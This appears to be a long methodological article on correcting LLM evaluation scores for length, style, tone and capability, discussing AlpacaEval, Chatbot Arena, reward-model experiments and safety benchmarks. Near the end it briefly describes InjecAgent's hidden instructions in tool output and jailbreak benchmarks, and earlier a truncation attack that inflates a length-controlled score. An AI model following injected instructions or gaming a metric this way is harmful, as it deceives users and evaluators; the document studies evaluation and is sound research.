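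Averaging over many answers per model reduces chance error, so residualizing should degrade rankings of models less than rankings of single answers. But correlations between criteria also tend to be higher for model averages. On Arena-Hard Auto, most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. At a correlation of 0.93, both averages would need a reliability of almost 0.99 for the residual to have a reliability of 0.8.

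If the evaluator rescales the residual to a variance of 1 to match the spread of the other criteria, the composite becomes even noisier, although the ratings haven't changed. The rescaling raises the residual's error variance from 0.16 to 0.46, more than four times that of the original honesty rating.

### When a residual answers the right question

A residual is the right measure of what a score adds to information someone already has. Suppose an evaluator already collects helpfulness ratings and is considering whether to pay for honesty ratings, which correlate with helpfulness at 0.8. On a sample of answers, scores from a fact-check correlate at 0.4 with helpfulness and at 0.5 with honesty. Helpfulness alone explains 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in the fact-check scores. The honesty residual correlates with those scores at (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4) / √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.3, so it explains another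 9%. The evaluator can then decide whether raising the total from 16% to 25% justifies the cost.

This is a sensible use of regression, and it doesn't require interpreting the residual. The consulting benchmark described earlier has a similar purpose in requiring each criterion to add signal that the others lack. In such cases, the evaluator can test a criterion with the residual and still score answers with the raw rating.

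In the same example, the residual is a poor replacement for the raw honesty rating. The raw rating alone explains 25% of the variance in the fact-check scores, while the residual explains only 9%. If only one of them is available, the raw rating is the better guide to which of two answers is more accurate.

Residualizing is also legitimate when the only goal is prediction. Lynam and colleagues describe a classic case from 1941 in which researchers wanted to predict pilots' performance. A test of mechanical ability predicted it better once the researchers also accounted for verbal ability, because candidates needed verbal skill to read the test's instructions. The researchers made no claims about the nature of mechanical ability, so it mattered little that the adjusted score no longer measured the same thing as the original test.

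Even a claim about added information can be wrong when the measurements are noisy. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found that using regression to test such claims produces very high false positive rates under conditions common in psychology, in some cases approaching 100%. The rates were highest with large samples and moderate reliability. Noisy helpfulness ratings capture only part of what helpfulness could predict, so the honesty ratings can seem to add something new when they are only a second noisy measure of helpfulness.

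## How do leaderboards correct for response length and style?

Chatbot leaderboards usually adjust for covariates such as length, not for overlap between criteria, because they have only one outcome, which is whether a judge or user preferred one answer to another. Their operators fit a regression that predicts this preference from the two models and from differences in length or formatting between the answers, then rank the models as if those differences were zero.

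### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people asked a public demo of the chatbot Alpaca. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model both answer each instruction. A judge model compares the two answers and outputs the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. In early 2024 the baseline and the judge were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

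AlpacaEval's designers randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, because the human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that models could gain a lot by giving longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction that estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

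The first step is a logistic regression, which adds up several terms and converts the sum into a probability with the function logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A sum of 0 gives 50%, and a positive sum gives more. For model m, baseline b and instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m's answer is

logistic[ (θm − θb) + φ · tanh(d / s) + (ψm − ψb) · γx ]

- The model term, θm − θb, is how strongly the judge favors m over b in general.
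- In the length term, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less.
- In the instruction term, γx is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψm − ψb is how much m's chances depend on it.

The second step sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predictions over all the instructions:

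length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[ (θm − θb) + (ψm − ψb) · γx ]

Suppose the model and instruction terms are both zero and φ is 1. If m's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, m's predicted chance of winning is 68%, and at two standard deviations it is 72%. The corrected chance is 50% in both cases.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the instruction difficulties once, from all the models, and then fit the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change the existing scores. They also put a mild penalty on the length coefficient φ to make it harder to game the correction by truncating weak answers.

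This correction is less drastic than residualizing win rates on length across models. If more capable models tend to write longer answers, residualizing would penalize them for being capable. In the AlpacaEval regression, each model has its own θ, so φ depends on how the judge treats a model's longer answers compared with its own shorter ones. Suppose one model's answers are 300 words longer than another's and its log-odds of winning are 1.0 higher. If 300 extra words add 0.4 to the log-odds within each model, the correction subtracts 0.4 and leaves an advantage of 0.6. If length predicts the whole 1.0 difference across models, residualizing would remove the entire advantage.

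However, φ can still absorb real differences in quality. A model may write longer answers to the instructions it can answer in more useful detail, and the instruction term only partly accounts for this. The correction also relies on extrapolation when a model's answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's, because there are few answers of equal length.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which affects the judge's preference. They estimate the direct effect, which is the part of the model's influence that does not pass through length. They also call length a confounder in places, but the calculation is the same either way. A mediator's influence is part of the model's effect, so leaving it out needs a reason. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable" mediator, which is a judgment about what to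 reward that a regression can't estimate. They acknowledge that their method assumes an evaluator wants to compare answers at equal length.

### What the AlpacaEval correction changed

To see how easily a developer could game the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues prompted models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. The models are now old, but the results show what the correction did:

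| Model | Raw win rate: concise | Standard | Verbose | Range | Corrected win rate: concise | Standard | Verbose | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 0.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

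Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on which of three prompts it was given. Afterward, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across six models, the standard deviation over the three prompts fell from about 25% of the win rate to about 10%.

The improvement was uneven, though. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15.2 percentage points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2, although it shrank relative to the model's higher corrected score. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, since a good metric should rate an answer lower if keeping it as short as possible left out something useful.

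Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two leaderboards rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the correction. The bootstrap p-value for this improvement was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Arena's operators later found that its voters also tended to prefer longer answers, so the better agreement doesn't show that length is irrelevant to people. More likely, the GPT-4 judge rewarded length more than people did, or rewarded it in different cases.

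The correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A fine-tuned Mistral model from Snorkel, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. The biggest drops in rank were among open models trained on human feedback. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

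They also tested two simpler corrections that others had proposed. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter.

| Metric | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative variation across verbosity prompts |
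|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% |
| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% |

Length normalization does surprisingly well for such a simple formula, but its result isn't a true win rate. Under both the raw and the length-controlled metrics, a model's score against the baseline and the baseline's score against the model add up to 100%. Length normalization divides by a function of length, so the two scores generally no longer add up to 100%.

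Length balancing can be unstable. If a model writes the longer answer on 780 of the 805 instructions, the other 25 determine half its score, so each of those 25 counts about 31 times as much as each of the 780. The regression uses all 805 together. Still, if the difference between 0.94 and 0.98 is not clearly significant with 38 models, the smaller differences among the three corrections are weak grounds for choosing among them.

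### Style control on Chatbot Arena

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar correction to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* begins with the site's existing ranking method, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts that the left-hand model wins with probability logistic(β_left − β_right). Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

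logistic(β_left − β_right + γ1·z1 + γ2·z2 + γ3·z3 + γ4·z4)

The four z terms represent length in tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the numbers of lists, headers and bold elements written in Markdown, a simple markup for formatting text. Each γ is the effect of one style feature on the vote, and a single fit estimates the γs along with every model's β. The ranking uses only the β values, so it compares models as if their answers matched in length and formatting.

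For each measure of length or style, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum and then normalized the result. Before normalization, a 20-token gap therefore becomes 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

LMSYS fitted the regression with different sets of style features and got these coefficients:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
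|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalizing means scaling to a standard deviation of 1, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer wins an otherwise even match about 56% of the time.

The coefficient for lists falls by 72%, from 0.111 to 0.031, when length is added to the regression. Longer answers tend to have more lists, so without length in the regression, the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. The length coefficient falls by only 7% when Markdown is added. This is typical of correlated covariates, where the weaker predictor loses most of its coefficient. In an ordinary linear regression with just length and lists, a correlation of about 0.31 between them would be enough to lower coefficients of 0.267 and 0.111 to roughly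 0.257 and 0.031.

The smaller figure, 0.031, applies to answers of equal length, but adding a list usually makes an answer longer as well, so neither 0.031 nor 0.111 is simply "the effect of lists". How the effect is divided between lists and length matters for explaining why voters prefer an answer. It matters less for the ranking when all the features are in the regression, because the model strengths depend on the combined effect of style.

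Leaving a feature out of the controls can change the ranking considerably. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, to 8th with Markdown alone, and to 10th with both. With both controls, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Much of these two small models' original standing apparently came from length and formatting, or from some quality correlated with them.

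LMSYS described the model strengths after style control as closer to "intrinsic ability", but acknowledged that the data were observational. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, could make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would attribute some of that improvement to length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

### Tone, formatting and waiting time

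In April 2025 the same leaderboard, by then called LMArena, tested whether voters also rewarded friendliness. Its *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji count and the answer's tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each model's answers on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. It was instructed to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was cheerful.

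Length again had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one. Emojis had almost no effect (−0.004) once tone was in the regression. When LMArena dropped length and formatting from the regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042, so tone overlaps with the other style features much as lists overlap with length. With all the controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose.

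Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this happens when users ask for harsh treatment, with prompts like "Roast me". A harsh tone is then part of what the user asked for, so it is hard to classify as style rather than substance. A regression with one coefficient per tone makes the same adjustment for these prompts as for those where a harsh answer is merely rude.

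*SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard from the data-labeling company Scale AI, uses similar controls. It collects votes during ordinary conversations by occasionally showing users an answer from another model next to one from the model they were using. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. The regression includes differences in token count, Markdown formatting and loading time, along with a term for whether a model was already part of the conversation.

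All three style features had positive effects, even loading time. Voters tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI hypothesizes that people associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but acknowledges that an unmeasured confounder could explain the pattern.

Extended thinking, in which a model does extra computation before answering, delays the answer and may also improve it, so controlling for loading time could remove some of the credit for that improvement. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from 2nd to 7th when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, and from 2nd to 3rd with all three controls. It's unclear how much of this corrected for impatient or overly impressed voters and how much penalized useful thinking. When Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, the thinking helped on hard prompts but made little difference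 on the easier ones that make up most of the leaderboard.

The case for controlling for Markdown is stronger. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not consistently format their answers when Scale AI called them through the API, and Scale AI showed voters the raw output. A developer could probably have fixed this with an instruction in the prompt, so the missing formatting is weak evidence of the quality of the models' reasoning or knowledge. Controlling for Markdown alone moved o3 from 9th to 5th. With all three controls it stayed 9th, because the other two offset this gain.

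The controls can also move a model's rank in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is fast and verbose, rose from 5th to 3rd after the control for loading time, fell to 10th after the control for length, and ranked 8th with all controls included.

### What Arena applies now

Style control appears to be the default on the main text leaderboard of Arena, as the company now calls itself, although its pages imply this more than they state it. The clearest evidence is an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) about the Search leaderboard, which ranks models that search the web. Arena's staff had noticed that style affected votes differently there, so they made Bradley–Terry without style control the default while they studied the effect. This exception makes sense only if style control was already the default for ordinary chat.

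Arena's *FAQ* explains that the company chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because it can easily include the extra features used for style control. The open-source package that computes all the site's leaderboards, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, also has an extension for style control. An outside tracker, LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the default view.

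Arena does not apply style control to every leaderboard. It publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, so anyone can see how much the adjustment changes a model's score. Its web development, image and video leaderboards have only one version. Arena also does not list a separate sentiment-controlled version, although in 2025 it planned to add sentiment control to every leaderboard category.

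In May 2026 Arena added two more terms to the regression for those four leaderboards. It had begun turning some one-on-one chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. It found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns.

The second bias could include some real quality, since a model may be better at continuing a conversation that a related model began, but the advantage depends on which model happened to write the earlier turns. Appearing on the left cannot make an answer better, so correcting for position removes no valid signal.

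## How much real quality does a length correction remove?

Length is harder to correct for than position on the screen, because extra words can make an answer better. If a model's good answers are longer because they explain more, setting the length difference to zero removes some of their real quality from the score. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem with Arena's style control in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*.

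A length correction can remove real quality even if the judge has no bias toward length. Suppose every 100 words of explanation raise an answer's log-odds of winning by 1.0, and padding has no effect. If explanation and padding vary independently and contribute equally to the variation in a model's answer lengths, a simple regression on length gives a slope of 0.5 per 100 words. A model that writes 100 more words than the baseline, all of them explanation, should have a win rate of 73%, but the correction lowers it to 62%. If the extra words are all padding, the correction lowers the win rate from 50%, which is accurate, to 38%.

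### What people prefer at natural and at equal length

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into the sum of two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability includes correctness, consistency and the absence of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it rises with length. They measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much varied content the answer contains given the instruction.

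They tested this split on GPT-4 Turbo's answers, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Pasting the same answer three times, which adds length but no information, lowered the win rate below 50%. Biased, illogical and toxic answers also won less than half the time, although their entropy was similar to the originals'. Asking for more detail raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. They concluded that length affects the win rate mainly through information.

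However, a judge that rewards information can still reward the wrong answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studies judges that compare answers about images. The judges' accuracy was above 65% when informativeness was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when it was misleading in half of them.

Hu and colleagues then compared the automatic scores with human preferences. They recruited 25 technology workers who knew about language models and assigned five to each batch of about 100 answers. The answers came from three prompts. One asked for brevity, one asked for detail, and a "quality enhancement" prompt asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

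They also proposed an alternative to the regression, called AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 wrote five baseline answers to every instruction, in bands of 0–200 words, 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each answer with the baseline answer from the same band, so no one has to estimate a length coefficient. These are the win rates, in percent:

| Model and prompt | People, natural length | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
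|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4, quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, quality | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
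| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, quality | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

People preferred GPT-4's quality-prompted answers to the baseline two-thirds of the time, but the length-controlled score put them slightly below 50%. Across the nine rows, the length-controlled score differed from the human win rate at natural length by an average of 13.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points for the raw score. Hu and colleagues took this as a sign that the length-controlled score has inherent problems.

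But Dubois and colleagues designed that score for answers of equal length. People who compare answers at their natural lengths are answering a different question, so a gap between their preferences and the score is not by itself an error. A reader may prefer one model's 600-word answer because it is more complete, but that model might have no advantage if both models had to answer in 300 words.

The matched comparisons are a fairer test because people judged answers of similar length. On average, the length-controlled score was 8.3 points from their win rates, down from 13.6, so matching for length closes about 40% of the original gap. The rest looks like over-correction, because the score was too high for all three sets of concise answers and too low for all six sets of longer ones. The same pattern appears when the score is compared with the judge's own matched win rates, so disagreement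 between people and the judge doesn't explain it. For GPT-4's quality-prompted answers, the length-controlled score was 8.4 points below the judge's matched win rate.

The matching has weaknesses too. Dubois and colleagues ask what would happen if the evaluated model wrote at the baseline's length, whereas Hu and colleagues change the baseline's length. Hu and colleagues' length bands are also wide. The baseline answers in the shortest band average 146 words, so a 60-word answer would still be at a large disadvantage. This may explain some of the gap for concise answers, which was 18 points for Llama and 22 for Qwen. GPT-4 may also write worse when it has to meet a length requirement. Its win rate against the standard baseline rose from 21% in the shortest band to 71% at 600–800 words, then fell to 67% at 800–1,000.

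A cleaner test would be to have each model rewrite its answers to the baseline's length, then ask people to compare them with the baseline's answers. If their preferences matched the length-controlled score, the correction would be accurate as an estimate of preferences at equal length. If people preferred a normally verbose model's shortened answers by more than the score predicted, the correction would have removed real quality.

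Even an accurate equal-length score would suit only some purposes. A company choosing a chatbot whose users will read its default answers needs to know which model's answers people prefer at their usual length. A developer who can set the length with a prompt may care more about which model writes better answers at a fixed length, such as 300 words.

Length matching can also show how much of a training gain remains when longer answers get no extra credit. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO made the answers roughly 40% longer. From the smallest model to the largest, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against the standard baseline, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against the length-matched one. Most of the gain remained after length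 matching, and the share removed fell from about a third for the smallest model to about a sixth for the largest.

### When a model never writes short answers

A length correction has to predict how the judge would rate a model's answers if they were as long as the baseline's. To do this, it needs some answers on both sides of that length, or at least near it. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. AlpacaEval does not check whether a model's answers meet it.

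If every answer is much longer than the baseline's, the tanh in AlpacaEval's length term, φ · tanh(d / s), is close to 1 for every instruction, and the term is practically the constant φ. The data then determine only the sum of φ and the model's own strength θ. Suppose that sum is 0.9, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 71%, and leave instruction difficulty aside. These three splits fit the judge's verdicts equally well:

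| Model strength θ | Length effect φ | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 71% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% |
| −0.1 | 1.0 | 48% |

The choice among them depends on any small variation left in the tanh and on the fitting procedure's penalties on large coefficients. More answers of the same kind would not help.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) suspected that this had happened to one of their models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 6.99 points, but its score on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, rose by only 2.45 points at its best checkpoint and 0.49 on average. The model that improved most on MixEval-Hard, by 7.65 points, gained only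 5.08 points in length-controlled win rate, and its answers grew by 520 characters.

They said only that a violation of positivity was possible. The 1,883 characters are relative to the model before training, not to AlpacaEval's baseline, so they are not evidence that the model never wrote a short answer. The fine-tuned model also gained up to 5.05 points on the August version of MixEval-Hard. But if the length-controlled score was wrong here, it was too high for a verbose model, the opposite of the over-correction in Hu and colleagues' results. A penalty on φ could have this effect because it leaves more of the credit with θ.

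The length correction can be unstable, as Hu and colleagues' results by length band show. Against a baseline averaging 364 words, GPT-4's answers of 600–800 words had a raw win rate of 71.2% and a corrected one of 54.3%. For answers of 800–1,000 words, the rates were 67.0% and 36.2%. Between the two bands, the raw rate fell by about 4 points and the corrected rate by about 18. The longest answers may really have been worse, but both sets probably contained very few answers near the baseline's length, so neither corrected rate is very trustworthy.

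D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when it fails the positivity condition. This would supply the missing comparisons, but the judge would then be comparing answers the model doesn't normally write.

### Raising the score by deleting text

Dubois and colleagues tested an attack on their own metric. They cut almost all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, which is appropriately low because most of the answers were now useless. Without regularization, the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%.

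The short answers lost and the full-length ones won, so the regression attributed the losses to length. With the length difference set to zero, it predicted that the fragments would have won much more often at full length. That may be true of the text before the cuts, but a user would receive the fragments. An answer that leaves out the solution is bad because of what is missing, and here the correction reduced the penalty for that omission because the answer was short.

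The mild penalty on φ makes the fit attribute more of the losses to the model itself. This lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw score. Of the simpler corrections from the previous section, length normalization raised the score by 3.6 points under the same attack and length balancing raised it by 40.8, compared with 8.5 for the penalized regression. Length balancing presumably does so badly because the few surviving good answers make up most of the stratum where the model wrote more than the baseline, and that stratum counts for half the score.

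To carry out the attack exactly, a developer would need to know which answers beat the baseline. But a model could accidentally benefit from a weaker version of the same error if it tends to give short, poor answers to some instructions and full answers to the ones it handles well. The concise answers in Hu and colleagues' experiment may be an example. People preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the baseline 10.8% of the time, or 29.6% at matched length, and the correction gave those answers a win rate of 35.2%.

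### Changing the length without changing the content

Experiments that vary length while trying to hold content fixed suggest that simple correlations often overstate the effect of length itself. One reason is that evaluators measure content badly or not at all. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates human preferences that depend only on content, with a hidden common cause that makes content and length rise together. The model predicting preference has the exact length but only a noisy measure of content, so it gives length a positive weight.

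A regression can greatly overstate the effect of length when content is measured poorly or not at all. Suppose content and length each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5, preference equals twice the content, and half the variance of the content measure is noise. Regressing preference on the content measure and length gives length a weight of 0.57, although its true effect is zero. If the regression leaves out the content measure, the weight rises to 1. AlpacaEval's regression has terms for the model and the instruction but no measure of what each answer contains, so it can have the same error.

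Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tested real reward models, which score answers during training. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to change only its length, then rewrite it again back toward the original length. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because GPT-4o also tends to fix typos and tidy the text. Both rewrites share those changes, so their effects should cancel.

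Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length. As they selected film reviews to make the positive ones increasingly longer, the length effect estimated by comparing average scores for long and short reviews grew, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. On leading reward models, comparing averages gave much larger length effects than rewriting did. The researchers suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

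The experiment also included a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including the one toward length. By the rewriting measure, the model had improved less than the plain comparison suggested, and it may have started penalizing complexity. This is some evidence that a correction aimed at length can remove something else, although the experiment can't show how useful that complexity was.

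The plain comparison in *RATE* is cruder than a leaderboard regression because it does not account for which model wrote the answer or how difficult the instruction was. None of these experiments fitted a leaderboard's regression and then rewrote the same answers, so it is unknown how large the error is on a real leaderboard.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested LLM judges more directly. He used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. He also used 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other stopped at roughly 40% of its length. The padding score below is the share of expansions that the judge preferred minus the share of originals it preferred:

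| Judge | Padding score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the shortened one in 88% to 100% of pairs. A judge such as GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore prefer longer answers in ordinary use solely because they are more complete. A regression might find a sizable length coefficient for that judge, but nearly everything the correction removed would be valid signal. For Llama 3.3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, more of the coefficient would reflect a preference for padding.

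The samples are small, and with 50 pairs a score of −0.12 could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the expansions, so the results may not apply to padding by people or other models. One passage in the paper still describes the preference as negative for all five judges, which contradicts these corrected figures. Even so, the large differences between judges are a good reason to test a judge on padded answers before correcting its scores for length.

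Sometimes length can't be separated from content, even in principle. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) compares short case descriptions written from a structured psychological formulation with ones written from an unconstrained prompt. With length controlled, the structured descriptions kept over 90% of their advantage on strategies and appraisals, and 73% on importance. On threat, the advantage collapsed when the lengths matched. Because "the content is the additional words", cutting the extra length would also remove the threat.

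Another approach is to correct only the part of a judge's preference for length that people do not share. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogues, people favored longer responses by 12.9% and LLM judges by 17.3%, so people shared about three quarters of the judges' preference. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about software repositories, answer length had a correlation of 0.18 with the difference between the judges' and people's scores, so it explained about 3% of the variance in that difference.

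Subtracting this smaller part would leave the judge with the same average preference for length as people have. That would preserve any credit people give for fuller explanations, but also any bias they have toward padding. An evaluator who suspects that the human raters have this bias would have to test them on padded answers too.

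## What is left of a safety score after capability is regressed out?

Evaluators may also want to remove general capability, especially from safety scores. A developer can train a larger model that scores higher on a safety benchmark and announce progress on safety, even if the model improved only because it knows more. Regressing capability out of the benchmark leaves how much safer or less safe each model is than its capability predicts. But capability, like length, can both inflate a score and improve the quality the score is meant to measure.

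### How closely safety benchmarks follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often safety benchmarks mostly track capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge. They standardized the scores on each benchmark and computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most across the models. (The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance.) This sum captured about 71% of the variance, and they used it as each model's capability score. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

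They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | +0.79 |
| Giving answers people prefer | Chatbot Arena | +0.62 |
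| Knowing moral norms | ETHICS | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | +0.81 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | +0.29 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | HarmBench, three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
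| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so several safety benchmarks correlated with capability as closely as one capability test does with another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The models are now old, and the correlations may differ for current ones.

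They recommend reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also recommend that designers look for safety properties that don't correlate with capability, and that developers not claim safety progress based on benchmarks that do. They do not recommend residualizing the existing scores. They think researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. For example, early work on robustness to corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later work gradually stopped using them.

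Ren and colleagues prefer to control for capability in the benchmark's design. Their best example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the correct answers. It is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" term that depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their refinement terms are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the more accurate model gets a much better (lower) Brier score.

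Among chat models, better Brier scores had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy. Dropping the refinement term and taking the square root of the rest gives a measure whose correlation with accuracy was only 0.20. This removes most of the influence of capability without a regression, and a model's score doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

### What remained in an audit of 22 models

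Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did use a regression to adjust for capability. They ran benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on up to 22 models released in 2024–25. Most of the models completed three of the benchmarks:

- R-Judge shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless records that the model calls harmless. Its *balanced accuracy* averages the model's accuracy on harmless and unsafe records, so guessing scores 0.5.
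- InjecAgent hides instructions in the output of a tool and tests whether the model follows them.
- AgentHarm asks the model to carry out harmful tasks. The less of each task it completes, the higher its safety score.

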